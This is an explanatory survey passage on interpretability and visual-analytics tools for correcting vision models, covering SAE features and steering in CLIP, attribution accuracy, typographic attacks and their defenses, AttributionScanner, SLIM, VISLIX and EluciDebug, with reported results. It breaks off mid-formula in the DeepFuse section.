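# Visual tools for acting on what is found inside a model: feedback, data curation and steering

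## From a pattern inside a model to a change in the model

Visual analytics combines interactive displays with computation to help people find patterns in data and decide what to do about them. Researchers have applied it to machine-learning models for more than a decade. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 259 papers and grouped them by whether the tools are used before, during or after model building. Thirty-seven dealt with training data and features, for instance displays that help an expert find wrong labels. Another 78 dealt with understanding how a model works, diagnosing its errors and improving it interactively while it is being built. The remaining 144 dealt with exploring the output of a finished model.

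A more recent group of tools examines the internals of a trained model. These tools show practitioners, the people who build, test or maintain models professionally, which internal patterns, image regions or groups of examples are associated with the model's errors. They also let practitioners respond by giving feedback, changing the training data or altering the numbers the model computes. Finding a pattern is usually easier than acting on it, because a pattern can accompany an error without causing it, and a change that corrects one prediction may not help with the next.

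### Activations and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way for a particular input. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which stay the same for every input. Many of the examples below use CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores how well they match by the cosine of the angle between the lists (their cosine similarity). To classify a photograph, a user writes one caption per class and picks the one with the highest score.

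Individual activations are hard to interpret because a single one typically responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites the activations in more readable terms. It has a large dictionary of directions, and it expresses the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few of them:

x = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + b + ε

Here x is the list of activations, vⱼ is the j-th direction in the dictionary, and aⱼ is the amount of that direction present for this input. The offset b is the same for every input, and the error ε is the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. A feature is a direction together with its activation aⱼ (some papers call this a "component").

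The SAE's encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a function that typically sets negative results to zero, which yields the aⱼ. Its decoder then multiplies each direction by its aⱼ and adds the results. Training favours both a small error and few non-zero aⱼ. The dictionaries are large. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs that represent 2,304 activations of the language model Gemma-2-2b with 16,384 features. For CLIP, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (*From What to How*, 2025) trained SAEs with 30,000 features and kept only the 64 largest activations for each image.

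That training makes no reference to human concepts, so the features have to be named afterwards. Dreyer and colleagues collect the images that activate a feature most, average their embeddings and pick the text label that best matches the average. The label is a guess and is sometimes poor. In one CLIP model, they found 17,455 features with enough activity to analyse, and for most of them the top images did not look much alike. Features with strong activations tended to be clearer (a correlation of 0.75), which helps because practitioners are likely to look at those features. The error term ε is easier to overlook, and anything in it has no feature, name or slider.

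### Association, attribution and intervention

A data slice is a group of examples that share a property and on which the model may behave differently, such as all photographs with a reddish background. One common reason a model does badly on a slice is that it has learned to use a spurious correlation, a link in the training data between a label and something irrelevant to it. For example, Dreyer and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on CLIP's image embeddings and found that a red tint in the background counted towards "not melanoma". There are several ways to arrive at a claim like that, and some give stronger evidence than others.

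The weakest kind of evidence is an association across many examples. For example, a feature that is active on most of the misclassified images and rarely on the others may be suspected of causing the errors. Even a perfect association can mislead. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied how CLIP processes words in images, and looked for internal signals that separate ordinary photographs from copies with a word pasted over them. One signal was how strongly a single attention head (a unit that moves information from one part of the image representation to another) attended to the image. It separated the two sets with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear classifier trained on the same task scored 1.0. The attention signal was still the better detector of text, because the classifier had learned quirks of the pasting and labelled many photographs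 with real lettering as text-free.

Attribution is a score that estimates how much a feature contributed to one output on one input. For a feature j and an output score y, such as the match between a photograph and the caption "nurse", the usual formula is

Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

The derivative ∂y/∂aⱼ measures how fast the score y changes as the activation aⱼ increases slightly. But a practitioner wants to know the difference between y with the feature and y without it. Removing the feature means moving its activation from aⱼ to zero. If the derivative stays constant over that whole range, the difference is the derivative times aⱼ, which is Rⱼ. Rⱼ is therefore a linear estimate of the effect of removal, and in general it is exact only when y is linear in aⱼ.

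Two invented scores show how this estimate can fail. First, let the activation be 3.3 and let the score y be its square. The slope at 3.3 is 6.6, so Rⱼ is 21.78, twice the 10.89 by which removing the feature lowers the score. Now let y rise with the activation up to 1 and stay flat after that. The slope at 3.3 is zero, so the attribution is zero too, although removing the feature would eliminate the entire rise. The second failure is worse for debugging because the feature responsible drops to the bottom of the list.

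CLIP's score is not linear in aⱼ either. Between the features and the score, CLIP rescales the activations and divides them by their overall length, and both operations depend on every feature. Dreyer and colleagues tested the formula on 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 images each, by deleting features from the images in order of Rⱼ. The score fell faster than when they deleted features at random or in order of activation alone. This supports the ranking but doesn't show whether each Rⱼ has the right size.

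Language-model researchers have checked the same linear estimate more directly, under the name "attribution patching". (Patching replaces an activation with its value on a different input, rather than with zero.) Early results were discouraging. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares the estimates with measured effects and reports a weak fit, with an R² of 0.27 and estimates about twice as large as the real effects. *AtP* (2024) traces many missed effects to saturated attention, where the curve is flat, as in the second invented score.

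The most thorough check so far is by Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They write the error of the estimate as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in activation and H collects the second derivatives of the output, that is, how sharply the slope itself changes. The leading term grows with the square of the change, so large changes are much riskier to estimate than small ones. Most of the curvature comes from the layers downstream of the feature, which means that nobody can judge the error by looking at the feature alone. Across 14 pairings of model and task, the error on the five most important components ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head that ranked 7th by measured effect came 27th by attribution.

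The same paper reports much better results for SAE features. Across 50 prompts and about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2, estimated and measured effects correlated at 0.9996 or higher. A plausible reason is that each feature is a small part of the total activation, so δ is small and δ² is even smaller. Estimates may be as good for CLIP features at the last layer, since little computation follows them, but a test on one small language model is not enough to show this.

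In an intervention, the practitioner changes something, reruns the model and measures the effect on the output, so no estimate is needed. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, class attribution as "correlational inspection" and hold that only a rerun can confirm a cause. That seems slightly unfair, because a gradient is the exact effect of a very small intervention. The doubtful step is extrapolating from that small change to complete removal. Their advice to rerun the model is still sound, and following it takes little compute for an SAE like the one Dreyer and colleagues trained. With 64 active features per image, 64 reruns would measure the effect of removing each one.

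Dreyer and colleagues followed this sequence with the skin-cancer classifier. Attribution ranked two features for red or pink tints among the most influential, accounting on average for 4.9% and 2.8% of the output. When the researchers then manipulated the red colouring in the test images, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. These changes leave little doubt that the classifier used redness. But because the researchers intervened on the images, showing that these two features mediate the effect would require a further intervention on the features themselves.

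A change that corrects one prediction is an instance-level fix until someone tests it on other inputs. If zeroing a feature called "text" corrects a prediction, the rerun shows that this direction mattered for that image, but not that "text" is the right name for it.

### Two ways to steer

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, not its weights, though Yuan and colleagues use "model steering" more broadly for any interactive improvement of a model. Suppression reduces a feature, possibly to zero, and amplification increases it. The tools use two different rules for making these changes.

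The first rule is to scale. The user sets a number m between −1 and 1, and the tool replaces the activation a by

a′ = a(1 + m)

In an example from SemanticLens, Labarta and colleagues' web tool, a feature labeled "woman" has an activation of 3.3 on a photograph that CLIP classifies as a nurse. At m = −1 the activation becomes 0, at m = −0.5 it becomes 1.65, and at m = 1 it doubles to 6.6.

The alternative is to add. Li and colleagues take the feature's direction from the SAE's decoder, multiply it by a strength that the user picks, and add the result to the model's activations:

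x′ = x + strength · vⱼ

A positive strength amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The two rules are closer than they look. If the rest of the sum stays as it was, scaling by m amounts to adding vⱼ with a strength of m times aⱼ. So scaling adapts to the input, while adding makes the same push on every input. The difference matters most for a feature that is not active at all:

| Change | Feature starting at 3.3 | Feature starting at 0 |
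|---|---|---|
| Scale, m = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale, m = −0.5 | 1.65 | 0 |
| Scale, m = 1 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Add, strength 2 | 5.3 | 2 |
| Add, strength −3.3 | 0 | −3.3 |

An inactive feature has an activation of zero, so multiplying it by m cannot switch it on, but adding to it can. With 64 active features out of 30,000, a scaling slider has no effect on at least 29,936 of them for any given image. Attribution also misses inactive features, because Rⱼ contains the factor aⱼ and is zero whenever the feature is inactive. Some errors presumably happen because a useful feature failed to activate, and a tool that ranks by attribution and steers by scaling will neither list that feature nor let the user activate it.

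Adding also has a drawback, as the last row shows. A strength of −3.3 removes the feature from an image where its activation was 3.3, but on an image where the feature was absent, it makes the activation negative, which an SAE with a cut-off at zero never produces. How the model responds to such activations is unknown. With either rule, changing a feature may not change the output. Labarta and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering had a real effect for only about 10–15% of CLIP's SAE features.

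### One failure and three responses

Text in images can mislead CLIP, a well-known weakness. If "banana" is written across a photograph of something else, CLIP may well classify the picture as a banana. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, credits the discovery to Goh and colleagues and cites the SCAM benchmark, on which such text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. A practitioner who sees such a photograph in a display that points to the lettering can respond in three quite different ways.

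One response is to mark the region with the lettering as irrelevant. This is feedback, a person's judgement about an output or an explanation that is used to retrain or adjust the model. Retraining commonly adds a penalty whenever the attribution falls inside a marked region, which favours weights that classify correctly while relying less on that region. Because this changes the weights, it affects every later input until someone trains the model again. People can mark only so many images, however, and they hope the model will also rely less on lettering in photographs that nobody marked. Only a test on such photographs can show whether it does.

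Another is data curation, which means adding, removing, relabelling or reweighting training images. The practitioner might add correctly labelled photographs with misleading words on them, so that the words no longer predict the class. A defence called PAINT does this. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) uses as a comparison a version of PAINT that fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet pictures with text laid over them. Curation doesn't change the model until someone retrains it. The effect can then last beyond that model, since any other model trained on the same data also gets the correction.

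Data curation can also change image embeddings instead of the pictures themselves. For the skin-cancer classifier, Dreyer and colleagues added random amounts of the red-tint direction to the embeddings used as training data, so that redness was no longer a useful clue. After retraining, adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 21 before. The researchers chose this change to the data based on a feature inside the model.

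The remaining option is to suppress the feature that responds to text. Labarta and colleagues show this with a medical version of CLIP and a photograph of a melanoma with the word "regular" written over it. A text-responsive feature has the highest attribution for the wrong answer, and setting it to zero restores the right one. This takes seconds and needs no training, but it changes neither the weights nor the dataset, so the model will make the same mistake on the next photograph with a word on it.

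| Response | What it alters | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the lettering as irrelevant | The weights, through retraining | Until the next retraining |
| Changing the training images | The dataset, and the weights only after retraining | In the data, until someone edits it again |
| Suppressing the text feature | The activations in a single run | Until that run ends |

The last row describes how an interactive tool works, but the method does not require suppression to be temporary. Hufe and colleagues permanently suppressed attention heads instead of SAE features. They ranked CLIP's heads by the share of attention each gave to lettering, then switched them off one at a time from the top of the list, measuring accuracy on ordinary images and on images with text after each step. They left a head on if switching it off did not improve accuracy on images with text, and stopped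 once accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point. At most about a tenth of the heads stayed off. Accuracy on ImageNet pictures with pasted words rose by up to 22 points, and the team released the altered models.

This differs from a slider in a web tool mostly in the testing, which covered whole datasets and used a limit on side effects fixed in advance. On three sets of real photographs with text, turning the heads off raised one CLIP model's scores from 54%, 51% and 62% to 71%, 61% and 76%. Defense-Prefix, which trains a single extra token and leaves CLIP's own weights alone, scored 62%, 83% and 72%, so it did worse on the first and third sets and much better on the second. Turning the heads off permanently also makes the model worse at using text when the text is what matters, a drawback the one-off version avoids. The protection covers only the summary token that CLIP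 uses for classification, so systems that also take in the tokens for individual image patches, as many multimodal assistants do, can still receive the lettering through those.

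## Grouping images by what a classifier relies on: AttributionScanner

Switching off a text feature can correct one photograph in seconds, but a practitioner with 200,000 photographs needs to know which of them share a problem. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) describes a visual analytics system that sorts images into groups, called data slices, so that the practitioner can judge slices instead of single photographs. The system needs only the images and the trained classifier, whereas many slice-finding tools need metadata, such as a tag for the weather or the lighting in every image. It groups images by what the classifier seems to have relied on, so portraits of very different people can end up together if the prediction depended mainly on the mouth in all of them.

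### From a heatmap to a slice

The system works with convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image in many successive layers. The last of these layers holds a coarse grid of cells, each with one activation per channel. In both case studies, the classifier chooses between two classes. The hair-colour classifier is a ResNet50, a common convolutional network. For an image of standard size, its last grid has 7 by 7 cells with 2,048 channels each.

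The GradCAM method turns this grid into a heatmap. For each channel, it computes how fast the class score rises with the activations, averaged over the grid. It then multiplies every activation by its channel's average slope, adds up the products within each cell and sets negative totals to zero. This is the same activation-times-slope product as Rⱼ, added up by location instead of by feature. In a ResNet50, only an average and a weighted sum follow the last grid, so the class score is linear in these activations and the product is exact. But each cell draws on a large part of the photograph, so a hot cell over the mouth doesn't prove that only the mouth mattered. The heatmap also never shows evidence against the class.

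AttributionScanner rescales the heatmap so that its weights sum to 1, and uses them to average the cells:

F_W = Σᵢⱼ FᵢⱼWᵢⱼ

Fᵢⱼ is the list of activations in the cell at row i and column j, and Wᵢⱼ is that cell's weight. The result, the attribution-weighted feature vector, has one number per channel.

An invented example shows what the weighting does. A 2-by-2 grid has two channels, one for plumage and one for water. The bird is in the top left cell, and the other three cells are water. Two classifiers share this grid and differ only in their final layer. The first classifier's score rises by 0.25 per unit of plumage and 1.5 per unit of water, while the second's rises by 1.75 per unit of plumage and 0.5 per unit of water.

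| Cell | F (plumage, water) | Heat and weight, first classifier | Heat and weight, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (4, 0) | 1, or 0.1 | 7, or 0.7 |
| Top right | (0, 2) | 3, or 0.3 | 1, or 0.1 |
| Bottom left | (0, 2) | 3, or 0.3 | 1, or 0.1 |
| Bottom right | (0, 2) | 3, or 0.3 | 1, or 0.1 |

For the first classifier, F_W is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for plumage and 3 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.8 for water. For the second, it is 2.8 for plumage and 0.6 for water. A plain average would give 1 for plumage and 1.5 for water for both classifiers, which would hide the first one's reliance on water.

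UMAP then places every image on a two-dimensional map. Images with similar vectors mostly stay neighbours, though the map cannot preserve all the distances between vectors of 2,048 numbers. K-means clustering divides the map into a chosen number of slices by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. Xuan, Ono and colleagues increase the number of slices until the slices are coherent, meaning that the average cosine similarity between each image's F_W and the mean F_W of its slice reaches a threshold of 0.8, which users can change. They ended up with 50 slices in one case study and 46 in the other.

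### The Attribution Mosaic

Fifty slices of a large dataset still contain many photographs, so the system summarises each slice in one synthetic picture. It takes the slice's average F_W and searches for an image that would produce similar activations, a technique called feature inversion. The search starts from the average of the slice's photographs and adjusts the pixels step by step, with a penalty on rough textures. Generating 50 pictures took under three minutes on one consumer graphics card.

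Each picture fills the outline of its slice on the map, and together the tiles form the Attribution Mosaic. The tiles don't overlap because k-means never produces overlapping regions. This is presumably much of the reason for clustering on the flat map, since slices clustered in the full space could overlap once projected. Users can colour the borders by accuracy or confidence, or split the mosaic into four panels for the two kinds of correct and the two kinds of wrong prediction. Clicking a tile brings up the real photographs and their heatmaps.

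The synthetic pictures vary in quality. In the hair-colour study, two isolated tiles looked like grey hair, and the heatmaps confirmed that the classifier was relying on hair for those slices. Another tile was an unrecognisable swirl of colours. The heatmaps for that slice highlighted the backgrounds, and the classifier's accuracy on the slice was 72.41%, compared with 98.03% overall.

### Spreading an annotation and retraining the model

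A user who has inspected a slice marks it as "core", meaning that the classifier relies on the right thing, or as "spurious", and adds a short description. A single mark is enough to start an algorithm called label spreading, which gives every other slice a spuriousness score between 0 and 1. The algorithm connects all images on the map, with a weight that falls with the distance d between them:

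w = exp(−d²/2σ²)

At a distance of σ the weight is 0.61, and at three times that distance it is 0.011, so nearby images count far more than distant ones. The algorithm then repeats one update:

Y⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = αTY⁽ᵗ⁾ + (1 − α)Y

Y holds the user's marks, Y⁽ᵗ⁾ holds the scores after t rounds, and T holds the weights, rescaled so that each image's weights add up to 1. Each round replaces an image's score with a mixture of its neighbours' scores and its original mark, in proportions set by α. The rounds stop when the scores settle.

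The resulting score measures how close a slice is on the map to something a person has called spurious. It is a suggestion about where to look next, and users can overrule it. It was useful in the bird study, where experts marked slices in which the classifier relied on water. A slice in a different part of the map then also received a high score, and the classifier turned out to rely on land there. Xuan, Ono and colleagues expect the method to do worse with many classes, because huskies and penguins, for example, can lie far apart on the map even though the classifier judges both correctly.

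The marks reach the model through Core Risk Minimization (CoRM), a training method from Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. Its idea is to add random noise to the irrelevant parts of the training images, so that the model can no longer learn from them. The original version relied on a large set of annotations of core and spurious regions. AttributionScanner uses the heatmaps of the slices marked as spurious instead:

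x′ = x + m ⊙ z

Here x is the image, z is random noise of the same size, m is the heatmap, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel with a heatmap value of 0.9 gets nine-tenths of the noise, and one with a value of 0 is unchanged. The team then retrains the classifier with the altered images in place of the originals. This makes the method a form of data curation, even though it starts from heatmaps, and it differs from tools in which people correct heatmaps one at a time.

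If a slice has low accuracy but its heatmaps are in the right place, the labels may be wrong, and the remedy would be to relabel the images rather than use noise. In the hair-colour study, the experts found portraits labelled "grey hair" that showed no grey hair, then found more in a neighbouring slice. The published before-and-after figures cover only the noise method, so it is unknown how much correcting the labels would have helped.

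### Results for hair colour and birds

The hair-colour classifier sorts the 202,599 faces of the CelebA dataset into "grey hair" and "not grey hair". The experts marked five slices as spurious. The classifier relied on the mouth in one, the eyes in another, and the background in a third.

The second case uses Waterbirds, a benchmark with a known, built-in flaw. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a model can score well by classifying the background. The experts marked six slices as spurious.

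The team compared three models for each dataset: the original, one retrained with noise on the slices that experts marked, and one whose retraining also used the spread scores to choose slices. They report accuracy on normal images, accuracy with noise on the spurious regions ("core accuracy"), and accuracy with noise on the core regions ("spurious accuracy"). A model that relies on the right regions should have high core accuracy and lower spurious accuracy.

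| Dataset and model | Normal images | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original | 98.03% | 97.21% | 97.62% |
| CelebA, marked slices | 98.03% | 98.02% | 96.93% |
| CelebA, marks and spread scores | 98.08% | 98.16% | 96.02% |
| Waterbirds, original | 85.74% | 82.99% | 82.83% |
| Waterbirds, marked slices | 89.57% | 86.41% | 79.82% |
| Waterbirds, marks and spread scores | 90.41% | 87.41% | 77.90% |

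On Waterbirds, the gap between core and spurious accuracy grew from 0.2 to 9.5 percentage points, which is decent evidence that the retrained model relies more on the birds. The gain on CelebA is tiny. The percentages match whole numbers of images out of 19,867, the size of the validation set, which would mean the best model got 11 more faces right than the original. Only roughly one face in 25 in CelebA has grey hair, so a model that always answered "not grey" would score about 96%, which left little room for improvement.

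The table omits accuracy on the affected groups. Xuan, Ono and colleagues don't report the new model's accuracy on the mouth slice, or how many waterbirds on land it recognised after retraining. Overall accuracy doesn't show how a model did on these groups. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, of which 133 are waterbirds on land, and the best model still made 115 errors, nearly all of which could in principle be in that one group. There is also no control model retrained with noise on randomly chosen slices. Noise sometimes helps training in general, so this control would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing the right slices.

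Ten machine-learning experts tried the system on both cases while thinking aloud, then filled in a questionnaire. None had worked on the paper, and six had more than five years of experience. Eight strongly agreed that the system helps to validate models, and six said that the spread scores saved them effort. But two were neutral or slightly negative about understanding a slice from its synthetic picture alone.

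However, the experts had no other tool to compare AttributionScanner with, and nobody measured how many faults they found or how long they took. They also knew in advance that the bird classifier probably relied on backgrounds, and worked as if they didn't know. It is unknown whether two experts would mark the same slices, or how much the retrained model depends on who marks them.

### A coherent slice can have two causes

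The method depends on the images in a slice sharing a cause, which the 0.8 threshold only weakly guarantees. One classifier could produce both vectors from the 2-by-2 example on different photographs. If half the images in a slice have (0.4, 1.8) because the classifier relied on the water, and half have (2.8, 0.6) because it relied on the plumage, their mean is (1.6, 1.2). The cosine similarity with that mean is 0.76 for the first half and 0.91 for the second. The average is 0.83, so the slice passes.

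More generally, if all vectors have the same length, a slice made of two equal halves passes whenever the cosine similarity between the halves is at least 0.28, an angle of about 74 degrees. The mosaic would not reveal the mixture, because a picture made from the average would show a bird on water and look sensible. A user who marked this slice as spurious would then cause damage in retraining, because the noise follows the heatmaps and would cover the water in one half of the images and the birds in the other.

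Xuan, Ono and colleagues tested whether UMAP puts such images next to each other by comparing each image with its ten nearest neighbours on the map. The heatmaps were much more alike than on a map made from unweighted features. Two related projects by some of the same researchers varied the number of dimensions. In SLIM, which uses the same kind of map, going from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy on the hardest group of Waterbirds from 78.2% to 79.7% when people had judged 60 images, but made no difference when they had judged 120. The VISLIX team tried between two and ten dimensions and saw no significant change in the slices.

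So flattening the space seems to do little harm, at least to the end result. But images with similar heatmaps may not share a cause, and none of these checks changes the images in a slice and reruns the model. Such a test would be easy on Waterbirds because its birds are cut-outs. A researcher could take a slice marked "water backgrounds", paste each bird onto land and count the predictions that change. If nearly all change, the slice has one cause, and if half do, it has a mixture of causes. Core and spurious accuracy come from such interventions, but the team reports them only for the whole dataset.

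Describing a slice in words adds another source of error. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied how people interpret the output of slice-finding algorithms. Even when a description fitted most images in a slice, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that fitted it. Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same slice.

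### SLIM: judging a few images and rebalancing the data

In *SLIM*, presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision, Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024) report worst-group accuracy, which is missing for AttributionScanner. They divide a dataset into groups by class and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land, and measure accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Rare groups matter most for this measure, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds are waterbirds on land.

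SLIM builds and clusters the same kind of map, but asks people about single images. A person looks at the image nearest each cluster's centre and says whether its heatmap is in the right place. SLIM extends these answers to the rest of the dataset by label spreading and discards the images whose heatmaps are probably wrong. For each remaining image, it computes one vector weighted by the heatmap, to represent the object, and another weighted by the heatmap's inverse, to represent the surroundings. It clusters the two sets of vectors separately and draws a small sample in which each kind of object appears in varied surroundings. It then trains the classifier on that sample in the ordinary way.

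The table gives worst-group accuracy for the version that curates the training set. The last column is for GDRO, which concentrates training on the worst group and needs the spurious feature labelled in every training image.

| Dataset | Images people judged | Ordinary training | SLIM | GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 120 (2.5%) | 62.6% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 200 (0.12%) | 47.7% | 89.4% | 88.9% |
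| ISIC, skin lesions | 120 (0.7%) | 56.7% | 79.1% | 66.8% |
| NICO, animals | 40 (1.8%) | 11.9% | 78.0% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-9 | 180 (0.4%) | 55.3% | 68.1% | no labels available |

These are large gains for very little labelling. A second version, which curates the validation set and retrains only the last layer, reached 91.0% on Waterbirds with 40 judged images. The question was also easy to answer. In a separate test with 60 crowd workers per task, 94.6% of answers about a Waterbirds heatmap agreed with the most common answer, compared with 81.9% when workers labelled the background. Agreement doesn't show that the answers were correct, but it suggests that yes-or-no questions about heatmaps are less ambiguous.

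The results are sensitive to the size of the curated sample. On Waterbirds, using 10% of the training set gave 89.1%, but 12% gave 82.3% and 15% gave 83.5%. To pick the best size with any confidence, a practitioner would probably need images with known backgrounds, and the method is designed to avoid that labelling.

Xuan, Deng and colleagues also note that a heatmap can only highlight a region, so it cannot show spurious features such as colour or lighting. This limit applies to AttributionScanner too. One such feature is the red tint in skin photographs, which Dreyer and colleagues found with an SAE.

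Most of these results are for ResNet50, a network that was already old in 2024. The team also tested a vision transformer, a more recent type of network. With this network, ordinary training reached 85.5% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, and SLIM reached 92.1%. The improvement shrank from 26.5 percentage points to 6.6, mainly because ordinary training did so much better than it had with ResNet50.

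### VISLIX: describing the errors in words

AttributionScanner users have to describe each slice in words themselves. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the descriptions, and it analyzes object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects they find, instead of classifiers. VISLIX starts from the detector's errors, both false detections and missed objects. It cuts out each one along with a region twice its size, converts both into lists of numbers with BLIP-2, a general vision-language model, and looks for dense clusters. Another vision-language model answers questions about each error, and GPT-3.5 writes an explanation and then a summary for the slice. Users can edit the text or create a new slice by typing a query such as "Car in the snow weather".

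VISLIX takes its vectors from BLIP-2, whereas AttributionScanner takes them from the model under test. A VISLIX slice is therefore a set of errors with similar BLIP-2 vectors, which is evidence only of association. Yet VISLIX's explanations sound causal. For one slice of a dog detector's errors, the explanation was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that the detector had boxed only part of the dog, or that the towels and pillows were blocking the view of it.

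Six practitioners in driver assistance and automated driving, none of whom had helped to write the paper, used VISLIX for 30 minutes each. One found people with horses by brushing over a dense area that the algorithm had not reported as a slice. Several noticed wrong or inconsistent labels, including trucks labelled as cars.

Yan and colleagues then took eight slices that three of these practitioners had saved for a person detector, retrieved similar training images and trained the detector on them for one more round. Unlike the AttributionScanner study, this one had a control, an extra round on the original training data. The team measured mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer that aren't there. It rose from 75.4% to 78.8% when they retrieved images by visual similarity and to 78.5% when they used the written descriptions. In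 the control it fell to 72.7%.

That is a good sign for choosing training data by slice, but the curated data helped on average and did little for precision on the worst slice. The dataset has no predefined groups, so worst-group accuracy doesn't apply. The nearest equivalent is the slice with the lowest precision, one of two showing people inside vehicles. Its precision, the share of detections that were correct, went from 38.8% to 39.5% with the written descriptions and fell to 37.1% with visual similarity. The control reached 45.7%, though it missed more of the people.

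A small comparison on Waterbirds suggests that the two systems complement each other. AttributionScanner produced seven problematic slices, mostly about backgrounds. VISLIX produced five, which also pointed to particular species, scenes and labelling errors.

### Work since 2024

More recent methods try to use even less human effort. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, gives two reasons for this: human annotation doesn't scale, and it can miss patterns that people can't perceive. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) presents a method for automatically identifying spurious attributes, such as a computer mouse that often appears next to a laptop. In the paper's comparison, the resulting models performed about as well on new kinds of images as those produced with human supervision, or better.

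*SpurCon* (2026), on medical images, keeps people involved but asks them to label only 10 images per group, or 40 in total for the four groups in Waterbirds. It uses these labels to estimate whether the spurious feature is present in each of the other training and validation images. It scores 95.4% on Waterbirds and 97.3% on chest X-rays at distinguishing images with the feature from those without it, but only 80.9% on skin lesions, where chance is 50% in each case. Mistakes in the human labels reduced worst-group accuracy less than mistakes in the estimated labels. Annotators have to know which feature to label, so SpurCon could not have discovered that the hair-colour classifier was relying on mouths.

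## Correcting a model through its explanations: EluciDebug, DeepFuse and CRAYON

In AttributionScanner, people judge whole slices. Three other systems change the model using feedback that people give on one explanation at a time. People edit a word weight in EluciDebug (2015), draw an outline on a photograph in DeepFuse (2023), and answer yes or no in CRAYON (2024).

### EluciDebug: editing word weights

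Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, ran an early controlled test of whether ordinary users can correct a classifier by correcting its explanations. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. Its classifier is a naive Bayes model, which is simple enough for the display to show the whole calculation. For each folder, the classifier multiplies the folder's share of the training messages by a probability for each word in the new message, and it picks the folder with the larger product. The probability of word n in a given folder is

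Pr(wₙ) = (pₙ + Fₙ) / (Σp + ΣF)

Here Fₙ is the number of times the word occurs in that folder's training messages. The term pₙ is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1, which keeps the probability above zero. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses.

The display has a bar for each word and folder, and dragging a bar upwards increases pₙ. Suppose a classifier uses ten words, which together occur 30 times in each folder, and "ice" occurs three times under hockey and once under baseball. The probability of "ice" is 4/40 = 0.1 under hockey and 2/40 = 0.05 under baseball, so each occurrence favours hockey two to one. If a user raises pₙ for hockey from 1 to 11, the hockey probability becomes 14/50 = 0.28 and the ratio 5.6 to one. The hockey probabilities of the other nine words fall by a fifth, because the denominator grows from 40 to 50. EluciDebug rescales pₙ as users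 label more messages, so that the edit doesn't lose its effect. Users can also add or remove words, undo any change and see at once which predictions have changed.

The 77 participants came from the local community and university, and none had gone beyond an introductory programming course, so they were end users rather than practitioners. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, in which they could only label messages. Everyone started with 10 labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible.

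The EluciDebug group reached an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the other group. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The EluciDebug group also labelled fewer messages, 47 on average compared with 182, and each of their actions improved the score about twice as much.

A second analysis makes this result look less impressive. The label-only classifier could use only ten words at a time, which the software chose. When Kulesza and colleagues rebuilt everyone's classifier from the labels alone, with every word available, the label-only group scored 0.94 and the EluciDebug group 0.87. So the EluciDebug group's 47 labels, without their word edits, did slightly better than labels and edits together had done in the restricted classifier. Part of the benefit of editing may have come from compensating for the small vocabulary. Editing still makes sense when labels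 are scarce, and for the same number of actions the label-only group never outperformed the EluciDebug group.

To measure understanding, the study also asked participants to read 12 short messages and explain why a classifier would file each one where it did. The EluciDebug group averaged 15.8 points out of 24 and the other group 10.4. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious link to the topic. However, only the EluciDebug group had a display of the important words in front of them during this test, so the result shows that people could read the display, but not that they had learned how the classifier works. Both groups did badly on the effect of folder size (1.8 and 0.6 points out of 8), although EluciDebug's display explained it.

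### DeepFuse: marking where a classifier should look

EluciDebug's bars control numbers that the classifier actually multiplies, so editing the explanation edits the model. A heatmap from a neural network offers no such control, because it summarises the effect of millions of weights. The usual solution is to add a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give the general form:

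loss = L_pred(f(X), Y) + λ · L_exp(ξ(f, X, Y), Ẽ)

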